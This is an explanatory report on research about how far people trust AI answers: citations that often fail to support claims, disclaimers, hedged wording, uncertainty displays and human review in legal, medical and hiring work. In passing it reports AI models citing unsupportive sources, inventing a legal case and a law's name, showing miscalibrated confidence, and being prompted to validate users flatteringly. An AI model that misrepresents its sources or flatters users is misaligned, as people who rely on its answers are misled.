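Readers can reasonably trust an answer more because of its citations if the citations usually support it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked four AI search engines and found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported. The second figure is lower because a sentence can have no citation, or one that supports only part of what it claims.

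Later tests also found frequent problems with sourcing. Wu and colleagues (2025) put medical questions to GPT-4o with web search, and the sources it cited did not support about 30% of the statements in its answers. In a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC the same year, journalists assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them.

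In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians judged the sources cited by a dermatology tool. They considered 60.6% of the sources supportive and found at least one that supported the answer for 80.2% of the questions.

These are percentages of different things (citations, sentences, statements and whole answers), so they don't form a trend. Suppliers have changed their products since the earlier tests, and current tools may well do better. But in every test, a reader who took the presence of a citation as proof would often have been wrong.

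### Who opens the sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both how people used an AI's answers and what they thought of them. They had 308 paid online participants answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI assistant that was right half the time. Theta sometimes added an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The table gives the share of final answers that matched Theta's.

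| What Theta provided | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with answers that had no sources or explanation more often when the answers were wrong. Adding sources without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and increased agreement with right ones by about 6, as a safeguard should. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

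Most AI answers include an explanation, so the bottom row is closest to ordinary use. In that row, adding sources to the explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 6 points, but people still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

Whether adding an explanation to the sources helps depends on how accurate the assistant is. Theta was right half the time, and participants did slightly better with sources alone (52.6% correct) than with sources and an explanation (51.5%). If an assistant were right 95% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would be correct 77.1% of the time with both and 71.3% with sources alone, because being persuaded would more often lead them to the right answer. A law firm might still prefer sources alone if accepting one false citation would harm it more than rejecting several good ones.

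When Theta gave sources, participants opened one only 25.8% of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect who was more careful to begin with. The more worrying result is that people who opened a source still got 63% of these answers wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

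Kim and colleagues had earlier asked 16 people to think aloud while they used ChatGPT. Those participants clicked on sources far more often, 63.8% of the time. The tasks differed, but people may also check more when a researcher is watching. A firm that tests a tool by watching its staff use it could therefore overestimate how often they check sources when alone.

Some errors were visible on the screen without a click. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. Participants still agreed with them 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent explanations. With only three such questions, the difference could come from the questions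 themselves.

### What people catch once they look

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied people who looked at the evidence, excluding those who hardly opened it. The 162 paid online participants judged 15 details, such as where a study took place, that an AI model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were false.

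The researchers gave some participants the full article and others the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The rest got a justification written by an AI model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the details were false.

| Evidence | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | False details accepted | True details rejected |
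|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI justification | 25.4 | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but it is a poor measure here because a participant who accepted everything would have scored 70%. Participants given the AI justification came fairly close to accepting everything. They worked fastest and were as confident as the others, but accepted more than twice as many false details as participants given the full article.

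The comparison is a little unfair to AI justifications. The researchers prompted the model to justify the answer but told participants that a different AI would check it. A model that looked for errors might have helped more. Still, a legal tool that offers to explain why its own citation is sound could easily have the same effect.

The paragraphs saved time without a significant loss of accuracy and made participants more suspicious, sometimes of true details. They may work less well for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of a text. People with the full article did somewhat better on those tasks, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. For the memo about the sales manager's bonus, a tool might show the court's sentence allowing employers to withhold a bonus but omit the exception two paragraphs later. The lawyer would then read a genuine passage from the right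 decision and approve an incomplete rule.

### Physicians and researchers

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the AI tool's answer and the passages it cited. They had to say whether each passage supported the tool's answer before they could keep or change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

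Following the tool would have introduced an error in the 48 decisions where the physician had started out right and the tool was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the tool, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These counts are small enough that if physicians had kept their answer in three more of those 23 cases, the share would have been 48% instead of 35%.

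Chanda and colleagues conclude that a displayed source can take the place of scrutiny. That is possible, but these physicians did check the sources, because the study required them to rate every passage, and the software had highlighted the relevant sentences. They may have mistaken a passage on the right disease for proof of the answer, or the answer may have persuaded them first and they then read the passages more generously. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't randomly vary the quality of the citations or include a version without them.

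The tool was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. Someone who learns from experience that answers with apparent support are usually correct will find the exceptions hard to spot.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed display with 26 research staff at NASA. Their software splits an AI answer into separate claims, matches each claim to evidence in the source papers, and marks unsupported claims. It also lists points the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't do. The participants edited two AI drafts about Mars exploration, one with this software and one with a simpler tool that linked sentences to passages.

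Participants' average trust in the AI model was 3.68 out of 7 with the detailed display and 4.22 with the simpler one, but they edited the drafts about as much with either display. The similarity between the draft and the final text, where 1 means no edits, was 0.75 with the detailed display and 0.73 with the simpler one, which is not a significant difference. Participants also found the detailed display harder to use.

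This measure of reliance counts changed words, regardless of their importance. Correcting the size of a Mars crew from 50 to 36 changes one word, while polishing the style can change dozens. With only 26 people, the study also can't rule out a moderate effect. But it shows that staff can become more doubtful and still hand in much the same text, so a trust survey isn't enough to prove that a supplier's citations work.

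### Citations to calculations

Financial work often needs citations to calculations as well as documents. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a panel that lists the steps and figures behind a number in an AI answer. The researchers tested it in two experiments, each with 90 paid online participants whose jobs involved data analysis.

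Participants rated ten claims about visitors to an online shop, from −3 for very inaccurate to +3 for very accurate. Some saw the panel, some saw computer code and some saw no evidence. In the first experiment every claim was true, and the panel raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. In the second, four of the ten claims were false:

| Evidence | Average rating of true claims | Average rating of false claims |
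|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without evidence, people rated the false claims slightly above the true ones. With the panel, they clearly distinguished the two, but the software had also marked in red each false claim and the figure or step that conflicted with it. Participants were therefore partly relying on the software's judgment, and the experiment can't show how well they would have done without the colour. In real use, software will miss some errors, and reviewers may assume that an unmarked number has been verified. The study also measured only ratings, not decisions.

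The panel could still help a reviewer catch the error in the furniture company's interest cover, where the AI tool divided annual profit by quarterly interest. A reviewer who saw "operating profit, full year: $480,000" above "interest, fourth quarter: $40,000" could notice the mismatch without searching the accounts.

### Ordinary conversations

Outside experiments, many answers mention authorities without linking to them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each made up of an answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from two collections of chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

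Among those answers, 31.9% invoked an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", and 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because in a small manual check, about a third of the phrases the software flagged were false alarms. Correcting for those gives about 21%, though the software may also have missed some phrases.

The second figure may be too low, because many links that users saw seem to be missing from the records. Only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine that normally displays its sources, contained web addresses.

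Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers, but this figure doesn't measure how many they verified. Biswas and Lin counted a message such as "Are you sure?" as checking, so Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, would have counted as checking when he asked ChatGPT whether its invented case was real. A user who opened a link, read the source and then continued the conversation would count as accepting the answer.

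The records contain only the messages between the user and the chatbot, so they don't show whether the user opened a link. The analysis also leaves out every answer that got no reply, including those that people copied into a document before closing the window.

To observe checking directly, researchers have to record where people go online. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) logged the web addresses participants visited in an experiment with a chatbot that was right half the time. The addresses show whether a participant searched the web or asked another AI system.

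### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they tested different people and made the evidence easier or harder to reach.

| Study | Participants | How they reached the evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Paid online participants | Hovered over a number to see a web address | Stated trust |
| Kim and colleagues | Paid online participants | Opened a web page and looked for the fact | Final answers |
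| Irons and colleagues | Paid online participants | Read an article, three paragraphs or an AI justification | Judgements of accuracy |
| Law and colleagues | Paid online participants in data-related jobs | Looked at a panel beside the claim | Ratings of accuracy |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians | Had to rate each cited passage | Answers before and after advice |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | NASA research staff | Explored claims and matching evidence | Stated trust and edits |

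Only the last two of the six studies recruited professionals from a particular field, 72 people in all. The other four used 953 paid online participants. None of the six tested lawyers, accountants or recruiters on their own work. The professionals' expertise is closer to that of people at a law firm, but the two studies are too small to give a reliable error rate.

The time and effort needed to check an answer explain some of the pattern. Kim and colleagues' participants spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't, and most didn't open one. Law and colleagues put the evidence next to the claim, where reading it took seconds. A display can make a fault easy to find but still hard to fix. The NASA staff had detailed evidence at hand, but they still had to rewrite the draft themselves.

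How carefully people check citations probably also depends on what a mistake would cost them. Kim and colleagues paid each participant $3.75 regardless of performance, so every extra minute of checking lowered the participant's hourly pay. A lawyer who misses a bad citation can lose much more. Suppose a five-minute check takes $25 of the lawyer's time, one citation in 50 is bad, and a bad one would cost the lawyer $5,000. If the check always finds the error, checking a citation prevents an average loss of $100.

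But the reviewer acts on the risk he perceives. If a neatly formatted citation makes him think that only one in 500 is bad, the check seems worth just $10 and he skips it. The citation makes checking easier but also makes it seem less necessary. High stakes don't reliably prevent this. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca signed a filing without opening the cases it cited.

A link to the exact passage makes checking faster without requiring the reader to trust another AI-written explanation. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, extracted paragraphs cut the time per judgement by 28%, and the saving would probably be larger for a 40-page court decision than for a short article. But software that selects a passage because its words resemble the claim tends to find text that looks supportive, whether or not it proves the point. The lawyer therefore also needs the surrounding pages and enough time to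 read them.

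## Whether warnings and expressed doubt change how far people rely on an answer

A lawyer who has access to every source still has to decide which ones to check. Developers of AI products try to influence that decision by having the products express doubt, usually with a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Experiments suggest that such messages lower people's trust in an answer more reliably than they change what people do with it, and that some also make people less willing to rely on correct answers.

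The result depends partly on the kind of message. The memo about dismissing the sales manager, which gives his notice pay as $20,200 instead of $22,200, could carry any of four:

| Message | Example | What the lawyer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" under every memo | There may be an error somewhere |
| Warning about one claim | The figure of $20,200 in red | This figure may be wrong |
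| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but notice pay seems to be $20,200" | The model may be guessing |
| Disclosure | "AI helped to write this memo" | How somebody produced the memo |

### From seeing a warning to acting on it

A warning changes behaviour only if readers notice it, understand it, believe it applies to the answer in front of them, and act on it. Todkar (2026) applies an older version of this sequence (noticing, understanding and responding) to AI disclaimers in *The Transparency Trap*. Readers can understand a warning and still not believe it applies in their case. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

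Some readers drop out at every step. If 80% of those who reach each of the four steps complete it, only 41% of readers act on the warning. If familiarity then cuts the share who notice the warning to 30%, about 15% of readers act on it.

People who see the same warning repeatedly can also learn that it is usually a false alarm. Suppose a tool writes 100 memos with the same disclaimer, and five of them contain a serious error. A lawyer who checks every memo will find nothing seriously wrong in 95 of them, and will probably stop checking. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, call this alarm fatigue and suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely. Most of the experiments below lasted less than an hour, so they can't show how a warning works after months of daily use.

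### Fixed disclaimers

Bo and colleagues compared a fixed disclaimer with other ways of making people more careful. They recruited 400 people online and gave each two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers chose at random to be good or bad, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

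The disclaimer seemed to help with the logic questions. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, the share who followed wrong advice was 44% with the disclaimer and 56% without it. The share who followed right advice was 71% with it and 66% without it.

A good warning should work this way, but the evidence is thin. Neither difference was clearly significant by itself. The ratio between the two rates was significant, but it was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of that ratio, so it could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio for the jars, or the accuracy of final answers in either task. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, in about ten minutes.

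Ibrahim and colleagues tested stronger wording on many more people, but against flattery rather than false facts. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, another saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group saw the same warning with an added statement that such validation harms relationships and well-being.

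The plain notice had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But none of the banners measurably changed how far people thought they were in the right or whether they meant to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out a small effect.

The furniture company's owner could have a similar conversation about whether she was right to be annoyed with the sales manager. She might believe the warning and still end up more confident that she was right. She may find a false fact easier to resist because she can look it up. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about hallucinations fail in the same way.

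In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed people genuine content and content with minor or major hallucinations, with or without a warning. The warning helped people detect the hallucinations without significantly lowering their belief in the genuine content. However, the researchers asked participants to judge whether the content was true, which invites more scrutiny than a busy lawyer may give a memo.

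Todkar suggests that disclaimers can backfire, because some readers take them as a sign of honesty. The evidence is weak. It consists of open-ended remarks in a survey of 52 people, and moving the disclaimer or making it bolder had no significant effect on their ratings.

The survey is more useful as a caution about asking people what influenced them. Participants rated the influence of "the disclaimer" at 3.12 out of 5 on average when the text had no disclaimer, and at 3.26 when it had one in a banner at the top.

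### Hedged wording

How a model words its answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

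In the best-known experiment on hedging, run in September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a personal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

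| What participants saw | Final answers that matched the AI's | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Personal hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. But people still relied too much on the AI even when it used personal hedges. When it gave a wrong answer with a personal hedge, participants got the question right 52.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI.

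The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, so they gave no clue to which answers were wrong. They probably helped because people who saw them were more likely to look for information elsewhere. Participants reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers with a personal hedge and 23.0% of those without.

The hedges may also have made people warier of the whole system. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants who saw personal hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The participants who saw personal hedges also said they were less willing to use the system, so a company might lose customers by using its most effective warning.

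A hedge would be more useful if it appeared where the model was likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined how much of a model's uncertainty reaches its readers. Their measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

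Steyvers and colleagues had the models write versions of their answers with low, medium and high stated confidence. They analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, readers' confidence became a better guide to whether the model was right, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions didn't improve.

Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so when they learned that option A was doubtful, they still didn't know whether to choose B, C or D. But a lawyer who learns that a citation is doubtful can look it up. Expressed doubt is therefore most useful to readers who can find the answer another way.

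Models don't yet hedge reliably. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research in which their hedges often failed to reflect their internal confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of current models, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A lawyer who checked only the points a model sounded unsure about might therefore spend time on easy points that were right and miss errors in the hard ones.

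*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. A worried client could therefore hear less about the risks than a calm one.

### Marking the doubtful part

A warning about a specific claim should cause less alarm fatigue than a fixed disclaimer, because it appears only where there is a reason for it. It would also show the reader which claim to check. Both advantages depend on the software marking the right claims.

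*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing uncertainty changes how far people rely on an AI's answers. The study had 192 participants and used medical questions and measures adapted from Kim and colleagues. The AI was again right half the time. One group saw its answers with no sign of uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

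None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and 61.7% to 64.8% with them. The red shading increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those shown no uncertainty, and searched the web less. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

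This study is the closest follow-up to the 2023 hedging experiment, but it used scores and colours instead of phrases like "I'm not sure". It shows that the gain in accuracy doesn't extend to every way of displaying doubt, though it doesn't show that those phrases have stopped working.

The shading also had a technical weakness because it showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, not how likely a claim was to be true. If the model gave "dismissal" and "termination" similar probabilities, the shading could mark a harmless choice in red. It could also leave the real error, $20,200, unmarked if the model had given that figure a high probability.

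Bo and colleagues had used similar shading in their experiment. On the logic questions, it cut the share of people who followed wrong advice from 56% to 38%. The share who followed right advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. Participants rated the shaded advice as less accurate and less helpful.

### Telling people that AI was used

Telling people that legal advice came from AI may not reduce their reliance on it, because they may not trust AI less than lawyers. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected answers from GPT-4o and from lawyers to 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. Members of the public rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice. All of them knew that some of the advice came from a language model, but only one group saw which.

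| Group | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated with new participants | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source named | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. Naming the source removed that preference, mainly because the lawyers' advice scored higher with its label than without. The model's advice also scored slightly higher when labeled. Different groups of people saw the labeled and unlabeled advice, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the words "written by an LLM" work as a warning.

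In a third experiment, people could tell the model's writing from the lawyers' more often than they would have by guessing. Mistaking the model's advice for a lawyer's therefore may not explain why people preferred it in the other experiments.

The ratings show what people said they would do, and a confident reader could still be wrong. When one question asked about a ticket under a "Road Traffic Offenses law", the model repeated that name and explained the supposed offence. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which has different rules. A reader without legal training would have little reason to prefer the lawyer's answer.

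Disclosure can still be worthwhile for another reason, since a rejected applicant who knows about the software can ask for a human review.

### Warnings to investors

Financial regulators have tested warnings for longer than AI companies have, and they have found it easier to improve understanding than to show a change in behaviour. In *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products*, Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018) showed British adults a fictional advert and web page for a contract for difference. This is a leveraged bet whose providers must now publish the share of their customers who lose money. A newly proposed warning on the web page improved understanding on two of three measures, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone traded less.

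Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested risk warnings for high-risk investments. Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues (2022) report in *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* that investors often treated the standard "capital at risk" line as "white noise". In a test with more than 6,600 participants, bolder warnings that investors could lose all their money improved understanding and made people less likely to recommend the investment to a friend, compared with the standard line.

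Another of these tests came closer to measuring behaviour. British customers can gain access to certain high-risk investments by certifying that they are wealthy or experienced enough. In a separate survey, about 16% of people reported that they qualified, but more than half of those who saw the ordinary form in the test certified themselves. Fewer did so when they had to tick the criteria they met and write a short statement of evidence. Simpler text, a time delay and an extra screen about the risks had no further effect.

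The written statement may have worked by making people think, by making lying uncomfortable, or by being a nuisance. About 23% of people dropped out when the form required the statement. The investments were hypothetical, so nobody had savings at stake.

In *The salience of informed risk*, Santorsola, Caferra and Morone (2024) ran a laboratory test inspired by warnings on contracts for difference (CFDs), using small amounts of real money. They offered 177 Italian business students a choice between keeping 10 units of money and playing lotteries that paid between 2.5 and 96.25 units. The warning's prominence varied by group, and the strongest version reappeared during the game. The share of students who chose to leave was 19.5% with the least prominent warning, 18.5% with the middle version and 38.5% with the most prominent.

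Repeating the warning therefore seems to have strengthened its effect over a session of about half an hour. This doesn't rule out alarm fatigue, which could take weeks to develop, but it suggests that a warning should appear at the moment of decision. Santorsola and colleagues observe that CFD brokers often show their warnings on the website before customers trade, not while they are trading.

Two important limits of the study are that the researchers assigned students to groups by the first letter of their surname, which isn't properly random, and that the stakes were low, with ten units worth only one euro. The plan for a larger registered trial, *Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior Mechanisms*, is to assign 4,000 people at random.

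According to Santorsola and colleagues, leaving didn't make sense for the students in terms of expected winnings, so the strongest warning apparently scared more of them away from a good bet.

TISA's *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024) raises the same concern about ordinary investing. TISA, a British industry body, tested a more balanced warning that also mentioned long-run returns, and found that it increased the amount invested by 21% among women and 7% among men. TISA's members benefit when people invest, and investing more isn't right for everyone. But a regulator that counts only the bad investments a warning prevents will overlook the good ones it discourages.

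### When a warning does more harm than good

The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose a warning on a legal AI tool reduces the share of wrong answers that lawyers accept from 60% to 50%, and the share of right answers they accept from 90% to 75%. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, lawyers who see the warning reject 10 more wrong answers and 135 more right ones.

If each needless rejection costs $20 of extra work, the warning costs $2,700. It is worthwhile only if each of the 10 errors it stops would have cost more than $270, or 13.5 times as much as a needless rejection. In general, the warning helps if

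W/R > 1.5 × (1 − e)/e

W is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, R is the loss from rejecting a right one, and e is the share of answers that are wrong.

| Share of answers that are wrong | How many times R must W be? |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 28.5 |
| 10% | More than 13.5 |
| 20% | More than 6 |
| 60% | More than 1 |

The warning therefore becomes harder to justify as the tool gets better, but it would still be worth having for court citations. If a bad citation costs a lawyer $5,000 (W) and a needless check costs $25 (R), the warning helps as long as more than about 0.7% of citations are wrong.

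This assumes that the lawyer checks an answer when the tool expresses doubt about it. If he instead drops a sound argument because of that doubt, R could be the value of the whole case.

The invented warning makes lawyers more cautious but no better at spotting errors. They accept right answers 1.5 times as often as wrong ones both before and after it. The published experiments suggest that some real messages do help people spot errors. The last column of the table below applies the same calculation to their results, assuming that 10% of answers are wrong.

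| Message | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | W must be more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented warning | 90% → 75% | 60% → 50% | 13.5 × R |
| Personal hedge (Kim and colleagues) | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% | 3.2 × R |
| Impersonal hedge (Kim and colleagues) | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% | 6.9 × R |
| Shaded words, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | 7.0 × R |
| Fixed disclaimer, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | No minimum |

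These figures are rough, because several of the differences could be due to chance. The AI was wrong about half the time in both experiments, and people who use a more accurate tool may react differently to doubt. Bo and colleagues counted only people who had first given a different answer, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the others. A firm could get better figures by adding known errors to a set of test memos and comparing what its staff accept with and without the warning.

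### Legal protection and actual caution

A warning can serve its legal purpose without changing anyone's behavior. A CFD provider complies with the rules by displaying its loss rate, even if no customer reads it. An employer that tells applicants it used AI has met the disclosure duty in Anthropic's policy, even if they all ignore the notice. A software company may also use a disclaimer to argue that it never promised accuracy. At least one participant in the 2023 hedging experiment thought the AI expressed uncertainty for a similar reason, "to absolve it of responsibility" if it was wrong.

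Showing that a warning satisfies a rule does not show that it prevents errors. This matters when legislators use warnings to protect people. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, recent proposals on social uses of AI focus on telling people that a chatbot is AI. In their experiment, this was the only message that changed neither trust nor behaviour. The FCA, by contrast, tested a warning for mini-bonds, a type of high-risk investment, and its *Choosing wisely* (2020) used the results to support making the warning permanent.

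A disclaimer on a tool's output gives a lawyer little legal protection, because he still has a duty to check the output. The disclaimer may even weaken his defence by making it harder to claim, as Stephen Aarons did in New Mexico, that he hadn't understood the risk.

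## How well human reviewers catch errors

A long document gives a reviewer many chances to miss something, so even a good reviewer lets many faulty documents through. In an invented example, a brief has 40 citations, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the brief has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors cuts the risk for each citation to 1%, but the brief still has a 33% chance of containing an error. If a second reviewer is as good as the first and works independently, that chance falls to about 8%.

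"Independently" here means that the second reviewer catches 80% of the errors the first one missed. Real reviewers seldom manage that, because the errors the first reviewer misses are mostly the hard ones. Suppose three-quarters of errors are easy to catch, such as invented cases, and any reviewer catches 95% of them. The rest are hard, such as misstated holdings, and any reviewer catches only 35% of them. Each reviewer still catches 80% of errors overall, but a brief now has a 19% chance of containing an error after two of them have read it.

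| Review (invented numbers) | Share of errors that remain | Chance that the brief still contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% |
| One reviewer | 20% | 33% |
| Two reviewers who find the same errors hard | 11% | 19% |
| Two independent reviewers | 4% | 8% |

Reviewers also influence each other. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca read the brief for flow because he trusted the colleague who had done the research. If the March commission is missing from the sales manager's file, ten people who read only that file will all miss it.

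A catch rate of 80% is slightly generous compared with the results of an experiment about threatened animals by Irons and colleagues. People who had the full article rejected 74% of the false details, and those who had an AI model's justification rejected 40%.

### Choosing applicants with a biased adviser

Human review is already the norm in automated hiring. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

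Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether human reviewers correct biased recommendations. They analysed the choices of 528 online participants in the United States, who had four minutes to pick three of five applicants for a job. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four had similarly good CVs. The fifth had a CV written for a different occupation. Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had scripted and presented as an AI's.

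Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated chance that they chose two white applicants.

| What the AI recommended | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| One applicant from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Usually white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Always white applicants | 90% | 85% |
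| Usually the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, people's choices showed almost the same bias. For well-paid jobs, the AI favoured white applicants 74% of the time and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor followed them in some conditions. When the AI always favoured non-white applicants for well-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose two white applicants than without AI.

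The participants weren't necessarily careless. The four good CVs were about equally good, so using the AI's advice to break a tie was harmless in any single case and did harm only across many cases. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a recruiter would accept a plainly bad candidate on an AI's advice. It does show that someone reviewing one shortlist at a time can pass on a bias almost in full without making a choice that looks wrong.

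The unqualified applicant is a separate test of attention. Participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), although the AI never recommended him. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds from their main analysis. That is sensible for measuring bias, but a firm would want to know about them. Few participants were professional recruiters, and they had about a minute per serious applicant, a limit the researchers chose to match real screening.

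Some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that employers use in training on unconscious bias, before choosing among applicants. Taking the test seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant.

### Law students with AI tools

Trials with law students are closer to professional work, but they measure the finished document, not how well the students checked the AI's output. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 students six tasks, such as writing a memo or analysing a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before answering, and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval.

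According to LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), o1-preview improved quality by about 10% to 28% on four of the six tasks, and Vincent by 8% to 15%. Most of the gain was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence of better accuracy was mixed, so a reviewer can't assume that a better-written memo is more accurate.

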